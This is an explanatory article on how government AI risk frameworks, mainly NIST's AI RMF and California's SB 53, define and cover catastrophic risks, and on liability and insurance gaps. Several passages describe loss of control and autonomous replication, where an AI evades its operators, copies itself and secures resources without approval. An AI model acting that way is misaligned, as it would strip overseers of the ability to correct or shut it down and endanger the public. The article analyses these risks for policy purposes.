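# How government AI risk frameworks treat catastrophic risks

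## Government AI risk frameworks and the risks called catastrophic

A government AI risk framework is a document in which a state or state-backed body sets out how organizations should identify, assess and reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Most of these frameworks have no legal force, unlike the European Union's AI Act, which binds companies directly. They also differ from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard against which accredited auditors certify companies. The best known framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency responsible for measurement methods and technical standards. China and other countries have their own frameworks. Most government frameworks contain far more on bias, privacy and reliability than on AI-assisted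 weapons or systems that escape human control.

Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The work took 18 months and, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, involved more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government. NIST wrote it for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector and at any size, including both laboratories that train models and hospitals that buy products built on them. NIST also publishes profiles, companion documents that apply the AI RMF to one technology or sector. The main text is still version 1.0, though NIST is revising it.

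The AI RMF is organized into four functions. Govern lays the groundwork through policies, training, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Map means working out what a system is for, whom it will affect, and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those problems and tracking them over time, and Manage means deciding whether to reduce a risk, avoid it, pass it to someone else, or accept it. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each an outcome to reach, and users may pick the ones that suit them. A bank that wants to score loan applicants with AI would list the groups its model will affect, compare error rates across them, decide whether to launch, and record who made the decision. NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency;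 explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, including the management of harmful bias. NIST sets no minimum score for any of them, and each organization decides its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will bear to reach its aims.

### How a voluntary text gains force

NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring the AI RMF, so any force the framework has comes from others who require it, most simply when they buy something. A government department that buys software can make the framework a condition of the contract, and a supplier that then ignores it is in breach. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. Dhiman mentions this in passing while comparing three governance instruments, and does not base it on a count of contracts.

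State legislatures can also borrow the text, as Colorado's did in a law it later replaced. The state's original AI Act required companies that used AI for consequential decisions about people to take reasonable care. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, a company could demonstrate that care by running a risk program consistent with the AI RMF. Dhiman adds that the framework could also support an affirmative defense, which lets a defendant escape liability even if the accusation is true. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The legal news site LawFuel lists risk programs aligned with the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 among the duties that the new law removed. According to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused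 on Transparency* (2026), the remaining rules cover transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them.

California's SB 53 of 2025 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The law, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish how they work national standards into their own safety frameworks. The state's Office of Emergency Services may also accept a federal guidance document in place of California's incident-reporting rules if the guidance is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this option and then falls short of the guidance violates California law, even though the guidance is not binding by itself.

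Courts offer the least certain route. A plaintiff in a negligence suit has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and can cite a government text as the standard. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests that a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* predicts that these practices will shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Both predictions come from lawyers who advise companies on compliance, and a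 judge could decline to treat a voluntary text as the standard of care.

### Everyday harms and extreme ones

These frameworks deal mostly with familiar harms such as bias, privacy breaches and unreliable output. Bias means that a system treats some people worse than others without good reason, as when a hiring tool marks down applicants from one group. NIST traces it to three sources, none of which requires anyone to be prejudiced: the institutions and society from which the data come, unrepresentative samples, and the ways people misread a system's output. Privacy breaches include leaks of personal data and cases where a model infers facts that a person never disclosed. Unreliable output includes wrong answers and systems that work in testing but fail when conditions change. Each of these harms has its own subcategory under the AI RMF's Measure function, but no subcategory anywhere in the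 framework mentions a weapon or an AI system escaping its operators' control.

The four extreme risks are CBRN misuse, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and autonomous replication. In CBRN misuse, attackers use AI to obtain or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with the model supplying expertise they lack. In a large-scale cyberattack, AI finds and exploits software weaknesses faster, or across more targets, than human attackers could alone, and the targets may include hospitals, banks or power grids. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or shut down an AI system. One way this could happen is autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself and secures the resources to keep running without human approval.

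AI developers test for much the same risks. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, currently agree on CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behavior. Government frameworks vary more in how they classify risks. In Chin's survey, the AI RMF prescribes no specific types of risk and instead describes characteristics of trustworthy systems. The Chinese framework separates risks inherent in the technology from those that arise from its use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: cyber offense, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

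A model that gives an attacker correct instructions for spreading a pathogen may be accurate, reliable, explainable, respectful of privacy and free of bias. It would fail on safety, and perhaps on security, since NIST counts misuse of a model as a security concern. Assessing it against the other five of NIST's seven characteristics would not reveal the problem. An organization that works from a list of dangers must at least consider each one by name, though it can miss any that the drafters left out.

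Extreme risks differ from other AI risks in scale, but there is little agreement on scale. The potential to cause deaths is not enough to distinguish them, because a medical device that gives wrong doses can also kill, and NIST already gives the highest priority to risks of serious injury or death.

### How large a harm has to be

Catastrophic risk here means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass casualties, very large economic loss or irreversible damage to society. Frameworks set very different thresholds for it, and some set none.

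SB 53 contains actual numbers. Under the definition in the AGORA copy, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
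- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

*California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, contrasts catastrophic risk with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

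The three forms narrow the definition as much as the numbers do. If a criminal gang directed a model through every step of a ransomware campaign that caused $3 billion in damage, the campaign would fall outside the definition on a plain reading, because it involves no CBRN weapon, humans supervise throughout, and the model does what its user wants. The definition also excludes ten unrelated incidents with 20 deaths each, since no single incident passes 50. It excludes any harm from a model trained with 10^26 computing operations or fewer, because such a model is not a frontier model under the law.

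The threshold of 50 people is not a natural boundary either. An earlier draft of the bill set it at more than 100 people, with the same $1 billion threshold for damage, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law also sets a much lower threshold for reporting incidents, requiring developers to report a loss of control that causes a single bodily injury as a "critical safety incident". A state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers who make them, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

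Researchers often use "catastrophic" for much larger harms. Chin defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities", or of severe disruption to the global social and political order. That fatality figure is tens of thousands of times the Californian one. Chin treats existential risk, a threat to humanity's entire long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risk.

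The AI RMF sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. NIST lists "catastrophic risks" among the conditions under which development and deployment should stop but doesn't define the phrase, so each organization has to decide what it means. Two companies could both read the sentence correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

An AI-assisted chemical attack that killed 60 people would meet the threshold in SB 53 but not the one in the earlier draft, and it would fall far short of Chin's example. Under the AI RMF, whether it counts as catastrophic depends on who is applying the framework. The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. A legislature needs a threshold that a company can check in advance and a prosecutor can argue from, while a researcher sorting scenarios wants to separate the very worst from the merely terrible. A voluntary framework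 for every industry has neither need, which may be why NIST left the word open. As a result, the claim that a framework addresses catastrophic risk can be true under one definition and false under another.

### Four levels of coverage

A text can also address a risk in a passing phrase or in ten pages of instructions, and counting mentions does not show the difference. The following scale of coverage levels was created for this reference; NIST and its counterparts abroad do not use it.

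At the lowest level, "named", the text only mentions the risk, by its usual name or in a recognizable description. To reach "explained", the text must also describe how the harm could come about, including who or what causes it and by what steps. "Assessed" requires guidance on finding out whether a particular system poses the risk, such as a test to run or evidence to collect. "Controlled" requires a measure that reduces the risk or halts the work, and a stated condition for taking that measure.

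Each level includes the ones below it. An order to halt development whenever a grave danger appears therefore counts only as "named" if it doesn't describe the danger or provide a way to detect it.

Two invented sentences about autonomous replication illustrate the ends of the scale. "Advanced AI systems may copy themselves without authorization" would count as named, because it tells a manager only about a concern. "If testing shows that a model can copy itself to an outside server, the developer withholds the model until a repeat test shows that it no longer can" would count as controlled, because it gives the manager a test, the result that triggers action, the action and a condition for lifting it. An outsider could also check later whether the company had complied.

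The scale excludes legal force because the two vary independently. A voluntary guide can reach "controlled", and a statute with penalties can contain passages that only name a risk. For example, SB 53's opening findings name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in a single clause.

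## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework says about catastrophic risk

The 42-page AI RMF 1.0 uses the word "catastrophic" once, in section 1.2.3, which covers how to rank risks. NIST writes there that when a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage the risks sufficiently. It gives three examples of an unacceptable level: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". Section 1.2.3 is the only place in the document where NIST says outright that work on a system should stop.

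### The instruction to stop

The instruction covers development as well as deployment, so a laboratory that finds a catastrophic risk during training should stop training. It also applies before anyone gets hurt, since the risk only has to be present.

NIST does not say who decides that a catastrophic risk is present. It refers to risks "which the organization determines to be highest", so the decision seems to fall to whichever organization is applying the framework. Often several organizations are involved. NIST makes everyone who develops, deploys or operates a system jointly responsible for judging whether AI is the right tool, and a model's developer and the hospital that buys it could each expect the other to stop its development or use.

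NIST also gives no test for when a catastrophic risk is present. Because it defines risk partly by likelihood, any chance above zero of a mass-casualty event is technically a catastrophic risk. The sentence would then require halting every model that anyone could conceivably misuse, which NIST can hardly have intended. Readers therefore have to choose a minimum likelihood themselves.

The condition for resuming work became looser during drafting. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), a comment letter from five researchers, quotes the earlier wording, under which work should stop until the risks could be "sufficiently mitigated". NIST later changed "mitigated" to "managed". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but managing it can also mean accepting it, which is one of the four responses NIST allows in subcategory MANAGE 1.3. On the loosest reading,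 a company could resume work after formally accepting the danger. That would defeat the purpose of the sentence, but NIST does not rule it out. NIST also replaced "the highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels" in the final version, which ties the halt more closely to what each organization is willing to accept.

UC Berkeley researchers wanted NIST to keep the passage and pointed out that the agency had already defined "catastrophic" for security. SP 800-30, a NIST guide to security risk assessment, has criteria for rating an expected impact as a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organizations or society. FIPS 199, a NIST security standard, grades the harm from a security failure as limited, serious, or "severe or catastrophic". NIST cites neither scale in section 1.2.3.

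The sentence appears in Part 1 of the AI RMF, which is background. None of the 72 subcategories that organizations work through in Part 2 repeats the instruction, so a company that built its risk program from the subcategories alone could complete all 72 without coming across it.

### Probability and magnitude

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. It sets no upper limit on severity, and it counts harm to society, the environment and the planet as well as to individuals and organizations. It also states that AI risks can be low-probability or high-impact. Extreme harm is therefore within the framework's scope, although NIST gives no example of it.

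The AI RMF contains no formula for combining likelihood and impact, but its Playbook, an online companion of suggested actions, does. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page on the Govern function, describes a typical approach in which an organization multiplies impact by likelihood and places the score on a scale such as red, amber and green. Suppose one product will almost certainly kill ten people a year, and another has a one in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million. Both get the same score because each has ten expected deaths a year. An organization may decide to treat the second product as worse, but the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The top of the Playbook's range also covers "irredeemable" human, reputational, financial or environmental losses, so lasting damage to a company's reputation could get the same rating as a mass killing.

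Likelihood is harder to estimate than magnitude. Under MAP 5.1, NIST suggests basing it on expected use, past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data". For an attack that nobody has yet carried out with AI, an estimate would have to rely mostly on that last category. NIST acknowledges part of this problem, warning that being unable to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low. It also concedes that where people have not settled how much risk is tolerable, a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable".

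### Safety, hard-to-measure risks and the off switch

The characteristic "Safe" comes closest to addressing mass casualties. NIST takes the definition from an international technical specification, under which a safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The August 2022 draft also mentioned physical or psychological harm. Amazon Web Services told NIST that this did not match the specification, and the final text follows it.

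The phrase "under defined conditions" could let a developer define the conditions as ordinary, lawful use and call a model safe even if it would help someone build a weapon. NIST partly addresses this problem by treating misuse as a security concern, in wording that UC Berkeley researchers had asked for.

NIST lists four things that make AI systems safer to operate: responsible design and deployment, clear information for deployers, responsible decisions by deployers and end users, and documentation of risks based on evidence from incidents. These measures work well for a problem like a faulty medical device, but less well when someone uses AI to build a weapon, because the end user is the attacker and there may be no incidents to document.

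Several passages in Part 2 are also relevant to extreme harm. NIST wrote them for any organization using the framework, and they include no separate duties for the developer of the underlying model.

| Passage | What NIST asks for | What NIST leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Go/no-go decision after Map | An initial decision on whether to design, develop or deploy the system | Which findings should lead to "no" |
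| MEASURE 1.1 | Measurement that starts with the most significant risks, and a record of any that the organization will not or cannot measure | Whether work may continue while the worst risk remains unmeasured |
| MEASURE 2.6 | Evidence that a system about to go into use is safe, can fail safely, and carries no more risk than the organization tolerates | How much evidence is enough |
| MEASURE 3.2 | Consideration of ways to track risks that current techniques cannot easily assess | What to do in the meantime |
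| MANAGE 1.1 | A decision on whether development or deployment should proceed | The standard for that decision |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Working mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to override, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use | What to do if the mechanism fails |

MEASURE 2.6 is the most demanding of these because it puts the burden of proof on the organization to show that the system is safe. But it requires this evidence only for a system "to be deployed", which leaves out models that a laboratory uses internally before release.

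NIST's *Manage*, part of the Playbook, advises organizations deciding whether to proceed with a system under MANAGE 1.1 to weigh its negative risks against its benefits. The guidance on this decision sets no level of risk that would outweigh any benefit, and it does not mention the instruction to stop. Under this approach, an organization could proceed with a very useful model but not with a less useful one that poses the same dangers.

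MANAGE 2.4, which calls for mechanisms to override or deactivate AI systems that depart from their intended use, works if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. It does not work once the developer has published the model's weights (its numerical parameters), because anyone can then download and run the model. It also offers little protection against loss of control, because an operator who has lost control of a system can no longer deactivate it.

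### Word counts

The AI RMF uses the word "catastrophic" once and never uses "loss of control" or "biological". It uses "bias", "biases" and "biased" 35 times in total, and "privacy" about 30 times. "Reliable" occurs 8 times, or 15 with "reliability", "unreliable" and "reliably". These counts include the contents list, headings and captions, but not the diagrams or web links.

The counts overstate the contrast in some ways. Nine of the 35 uses of "bias" come from an appendix on how people work with AI, and mostly concern the biases of people and organizations. The counts also don't measure how strong the guidance is. The one use of "catastrophic" comes with an instruction to halt, while under MEASURE 2.11 NIST asks organizations only to evaluate bias and document the results. The framework can also cover a risk it never names, since a biological attack plainly endangers human life. And mentioning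 biological weapons often would not necessarily help anyone test for them.

The numbers do reflect how much explanation each subject receives. NIST explains where bias comes from and refers readers to a separate publication for more, but it offers managers no comparable help with biological weapons.

### One case, step by step

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a general-purpose chatbot. In a trial, volunteers without scientific training plan a mass-casualty attack on paper. Half use the model and half use only a search engine, and those with the model make noticeably fewer mistakes. The result is worrying, but the trial is small and tests only written plans, so it doesn't prove that the model would help a real attacker.

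Under GOVERN 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for the risks of developing and deploying a system, so the trial team cannot make the decision on its own. GOVERN 4.3 calls for practices that enable testing and information sharing. NIST does not specify who should receive the information, so the developer could withhold the result from public health and security officials and still follow the framework.

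**Map.** The developer next records the magnitude and likelihood of the harm, as MAP 5.1 calls for. Magnitude is easy enough to estimate here. For likelihood, the developer would have to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them would turn to this model, and how many would succeed only because of it. The trial provides only weak evidence on the last question, and NIST supplies no method for answering the other two. NIST then expects an initial go/no-go decision but doesn't indicate whether a result like this one should lead to a "no".

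Under MEASURE 1.1, catastrophic risk belongs at the top of the list of risks to measure. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessment by internal experts who are not the system's front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both, so a developer could comply without bringing in an outsider. NIST lets each organization decide, based on its own risk tolerance, whether to consult domain experts such as biologists.

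Under MEASURE 2.6, the developer should not release the model yet, because the trial has not shown that the model is safe and NIST warns against treating a poorly measured risk as a low one. But NIST does not say how large a better trial should be, or how big a difference between the two groups would count as dangerous.

**Manage.** The executives must now decide whether a catastrophic risk is present. If they decide one is, under section 1.2.3 they should stop release and further development. If they decide the trial shows only that such a risk is possible, they can choose any of the four responses in MANAGE 1.3.

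Suppose the developer adds a filter that blocks questions about weapons, and in a repeat trial the two groups do equally well. NIST does not explain how to tell whether the risk is now "sufficiently managed". It does not say whether someone should first try to defeat the filter, who should check the result, or whether a filter is enough if the developer later publishes the weights. Under MANAGE 1.4, the developer also documents the remaining risks that buyers and end users face. The people an attacker would target are usually neither, although NIST mentions affected communities in its discussion of remaining risk in section 1.2.3.

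### Whether a neutral text is enough

The usual defense of the AI RMF is that it covers these dangers without naming them. NIST wanted a framework that would apply to any AI technology, and describes it as a catalog of outcomes rather than a set of "one-size-fits-all requirements". Dhiman writes that the framework is meant to stay applicable as technology changes. Amazon Web Services argued similarly in its comments, adding that for low-risk uses, measuring qualities such as robustness and explainability may not be worth the cost. A hospital buying scheduling software, for example, does not need a chapter on pathogens. NIST also defines harm broadly enough that a developer who finds a weapons risk has to address it somewhere.

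The defense works for part of the example. Once the developer has its trial result, it can use the four functions to assign responsibility, rank the risk, delay release and consider a halt, even if the framework never uses the word "biological".

But the developer in the example had already thought of running a weapons trial, which might not occur to someone working only from the AI RMF. NIST does list anticipating risks "beyond intended use" among the benefits of mapping, which could prompt a careful team to think of one. UC Berkeley's researchers asked NIST to make identifying cases of misuse a clearer part of MAP 5.1 and possibly MAP 1.1. In the final version, MAP 1.1 mentions intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses and negative impacts, and MAP 5.1 mentions expected and past uses, but neither mentions misuse.

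NIST's decision to leave risk tolerance to each organization explains the missing threshold better than neutrality does. NIST could have written a rule that applied to every technology, for example that work should stop when the estimated chance of more than a certain number of deaths exceeds a stated figure. Agreeing on the figures would have been hard, and estimating the chance harder, but the rule would still have been neutral.

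NIST singled out bias and privacy among the possible harms, which is defensible because these problems can arise in almost any organization that uses AI, whereas only a few developers build models that could help with a weapon. It makes sense to put a rare danger in a companion document for the people it concerns. NIST provided for profiles on large language models from the start, and it published one for generative AI in July 2024. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues had already begun drafting guidance on catastrophic risks in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), while NIST was still writing the main framework. It is fair to defend the AI RMF as never having been meant to cover everything on its own, but that defense does not help an organization that reads only the main text.

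### Coverage of each extreme risk

The AI RMF's rating for catastrophic risk in general is "named" because NIST uses the phrase but does not describe how such a harm could happen. Its ratings for the four specific risks are lower, with one possible exception.

| Risk | Closest passage | Coverage level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | Danger to human life (section 3.2); "abuse or misuse" of a model (section 3.3) | Not named |
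| Large-scale cyberattacks | "Security abuses enabled by AI systems" (Appendix B) | Named, on a generous reading |
| Loss of control | Ability to shut down a system that deviates from expected behavior (section 3.2); deactivation (MANAGE 2.4) | Not named |
| Autonomous replication | Exfiltration of models through system endpoints (section 3.3) | Not named |

The cyberattack rating is based on a few words in a list of problems that earlier guidance did not address. NIST's discussion of security is mostly about attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data, rather than attacks that use them. The passage on exfiltration appears among common security concerns such as data poisoning, and it does not describe a model copying itself.

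On loss of control, the framework falls short of the highest level on the scale, which requires a control. Each level includes the ones below it, and NIST never describes a system that people cannot correct or switch off. In MANAGE 2.4, it assumes that deactivation will work. This is the most debatable case, because a shutdown mechanism with a stated trigger is arguably a control.

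## Risk to the organization and harm to society

NIST's AI RMF defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", a definition taken from ISO 31000, an international standard for organizations of any kind. Under this definition, managers control their own organization, but it doesn't specify whose losses they should count. NIST addresses that question in its list of possible harms.

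Companies' existing risk programs deal largely with threats to the company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the common types as financial, legal, reputational, operational and strategic. The paper calls these business risks and separates them from societal risks such as deaths, economic damage and social disruption.

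NIST recommends managing AI risks within an organization's wider risk program, alongside cybersecurity and privacy. That suits a bank whose chatbot gives customers bad advice, since the bank bears the resulting complaints, refunds and fines. It is a poor fit for a developer whose model could help someone spread a pathogen, because nearly all the loss would fall on people who have never dealt with the company.

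### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

NIST does not prescribe risk tolerance, so organizations usually set their own. Law, industry norms and public policy can influence their choices, and NIST expects tolerances to differ because organizations have different priorities and resources. Where no established guideline exists, organizations "should define reasonable risk tolerance", but NIST does not explain what would make a tolerance unreasonable. Under the Govern function, NIST leaves the decision to an organization's governing authorities, usually the board in a company, who also determine its mission, goals and culture.

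NIST describes risk tolerance as readiness to "bear the risk". This fits a warehouse that buys sorting software and will pay for its mistakes, but when a frontier developer sets its tolerance, the board is mostly deciding how much risk other people will bear.

### Why catastrophe may get too little weight

The argument that this arrangement underweights catastrophe has four premises:

- Where no regulator has set a limit, the company decides how much risk is tolerable.
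- Most of the harm in a catastrophe falls on people outside the company.
- The company cannot lose more than it owns.
- The company sets its tolerance according to what it stands to lose.

If all four hold, a company will accept risks that society would reject after counting all the harm.

The premise about who decides comes from NIST's text. The premise about outsiders describes what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone with no part in the activity that caused it. Chin defines the term in much the same way, yet classifies CBRN misuse as a risk whose effects mostly stay with those directly involved. That is hard to accept, since the victims of a biological attack usually have no dealings with the attacker or the developer. The premise that losses are capped comes from company law, under which shareholders can normally lose no more than they invested. The premise about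 motive is the easiest to dispute, and most replies to the argument target it.

### The judgment-proof problem

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how a party behaves when it cannot lose more than it owns. He calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay a court judgment in full. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

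As a result, people take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage, and they spend too little on precautions. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

In the model, *x* is the cost of the care an injurer takes, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* is the loss. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. An injurer with assets *y* smaller than *L*, who must pay for any harm and cares only about average outcomes, minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. Society gains from another dollar of care as long as it lowers the probability of an accident by more than 1/*L*, but the injurer stops spending once the reduction falls below 1/*y*.

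Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | At most $20 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | At most $2 million |
| Yearly gain from halving the risk | $50 million | At most $1 million |

A safeguard that cost $10 million a year and halved the risk would save society far more than it cost, but the developer would lose money on it. The developer's figures are upper limits because the victims might not win in court. If they had a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected loss would drop to $1 million.

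The developer bears one-fiftieth of the expected harm whatever the disaster's probability, because raising or lowering that probability changes the developer's expected loss and the total expected harm by the same factor. The fraction depends only on the size of the company relative to the size of the disaster.

Some AI companies are much larger than the one in the example. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that four frontier developers, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, could each pay $20 billion in damages because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout takes $20 billion to be about the most that one company can insure commercially.

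Trout is less sure about start-ups, whose main assets are software, know-how and employees who can leave. That description is already out of date for at least one of them, Anthropic, whose annualized revenue has grown several times over since Trout put it at about $2 billion.

But $20 billion is a much easier test than $1 trillion. A company with $500 billion to lose would still bear only half of the $1 trillion harm in the example. The owners of a company worth $3 trillion could in principle bear all of it, so the argument is weakest for the largest developers.

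This applies more strongly to small companies that sell software to many people. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that sell automated legal help to thousands of users at low cost. One systematic error could harm all of them, and the company might be unable to pay even a fraction of the damages.

Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where a careful injurer owes nothing, than under strict liability, where the injurer pays regardless of care. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would cut the developer's risk by a tenth, and a court would accept it as sufficient care. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer $200,000 a year in expected losses, so it would not be worth buying. Under negligence, it would save the full $2 million.

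Barrett and colleagues suggest that courts may treat use of the AI RMF as evidence of due care. If they do, a company that set itself a high risk tolerance and stayed within it could claim to have been careful, even though it chose the limit itself. A court could find the tolerance unreasonable, but it would need a standard from outside the AI RMF to do so.

### Replies to the argument

NIST does tell organizations to consider outsiders. It counts harm to society and the planet, and it quotes a definition of social responsibility that covers an organization's effects on society and the environment. A conscientious developer that followed this advice would record the full $1 trillion and might well buy the $10 million safeguard.

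The reply does not show that companies will act on what they record. NIST writes in *Framing Risk* (2023), the online version of the AI RMF's first section, that using the framework alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". It expects those to come from senior leaders and from changes in the culture of a company or industry.

Reputation gives companies a reason to avoid even harms that no court would make them pay for. It works best when the victims are customers, who can go elsewhere. According to Trout, market pressure adds much less when an accident hurts people who never bought the product. Trout also compares a major AI accident to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and argues that it would damage the whole industry. Each developer would bear only part of that damage, so it has less reason to prevent such an accident. Reputation also doesn't increase the most a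 company can lose, because a bankrupt company has no future sales to protect.

Insurers can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them, but Shavell's model shows why a company might not buy enough insurance. If the premium exactly matched the risk, the developer would pay $100 million a year to cover the full $1 trillion. About $98 million of that premium would cover harm that the developer could never have paid for itself.

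No insurer sells such a policy. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payout for any single claim. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

A government could make insurance compulsory. Shavell expects this to work if insurers can see how careful a company is and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, insurance could make things worse. A utility with $200 million in assets and a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that financial requirements can keep out companies with few assets whose activities would be worthwhile.

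Trout has proposed two versions for AI. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he borrows from nuclear power, where the law makes the operator alone liable, whether or not it was careless, up to a fixed cap. He would set the cap well above what an AI developer could pay and require insurance up to that amount. In a 2025 article, he favors a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages a specialist insurer, ideally one owned by the companies it covers. Trout has a professional interest in AI insurance, though he also lists ways insurers fail to reduce risk. Commercial insurance could narrow the gap in the example, but at about $20 billion per company it would cover only 2 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

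**Regulators** can impose fines and conditions that do not depend on anyone winning a lawsuit. Prosecutors can seek prison sentences, and Shavell notes that the threat of prison may deter people who have too little money for damages to matter. NIST also tells organizations to follow existing rules on risk criteria and tolerance, so if a regulator set a limit for catastrophic AI risk, companies using the AI RMF would be expected to adopt it even if NIST did not revise the framework. This is the strongest of the replies, but it works only if a regulator has acted. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that regulators were only starting to discuss limits on the probability of harm from frontier AI.

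### Thresholds set by public authority

Under a public risk threshold, a regulator rather than the company would set the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given harm, and a company above that level would have to reduce the risk before going ahead. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for AI developers, defines risk tolerance as the total level of risk from AI that society, rather than a single organization, is willing to accept. According to the proposal, no developer had explicitly set such a tolerance. It recommends that developers set one in the meantime, after consulting the public and any available regulators.

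Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries set limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of more than 1 in 10,000 that a plant kills a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

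Regulators often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. If the $1 trillion disaster killed 1,000 people, the developer in the example would exceed even the most lenient limit by a factor of 100.

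That wide range also shows that safety science alone does not determine the limit. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and US nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Few weighed costs and benefits systematically. An AI regulator would have less to copy. Nuclear regulators can count the people living near a plant, but someone could use a model to cause harm anywhere in the world. A limit based on harm within 12 months would also miss harm from a weapon that took several years to build.

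Governments took up the idea in 2024. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recount that 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul that May to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable". Twenty-seven countries and the European Union announced there that they intended to define thresholds before the next summit, in France. In October a White House memorandum called on federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked for public input on thresholds.

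According to Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley, there was still no common definition or scale by February 2025. They recommend building in a margin of safety and accepting "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce. They also want thresholds for discrimination and misinformation, arguing that a focus on advanced misuse neglects harms AI already causes. Including these harms makes thresholds harder to set, because a regulator can't count the victims of widespread discrimination the way it would count deaths in a single accident.

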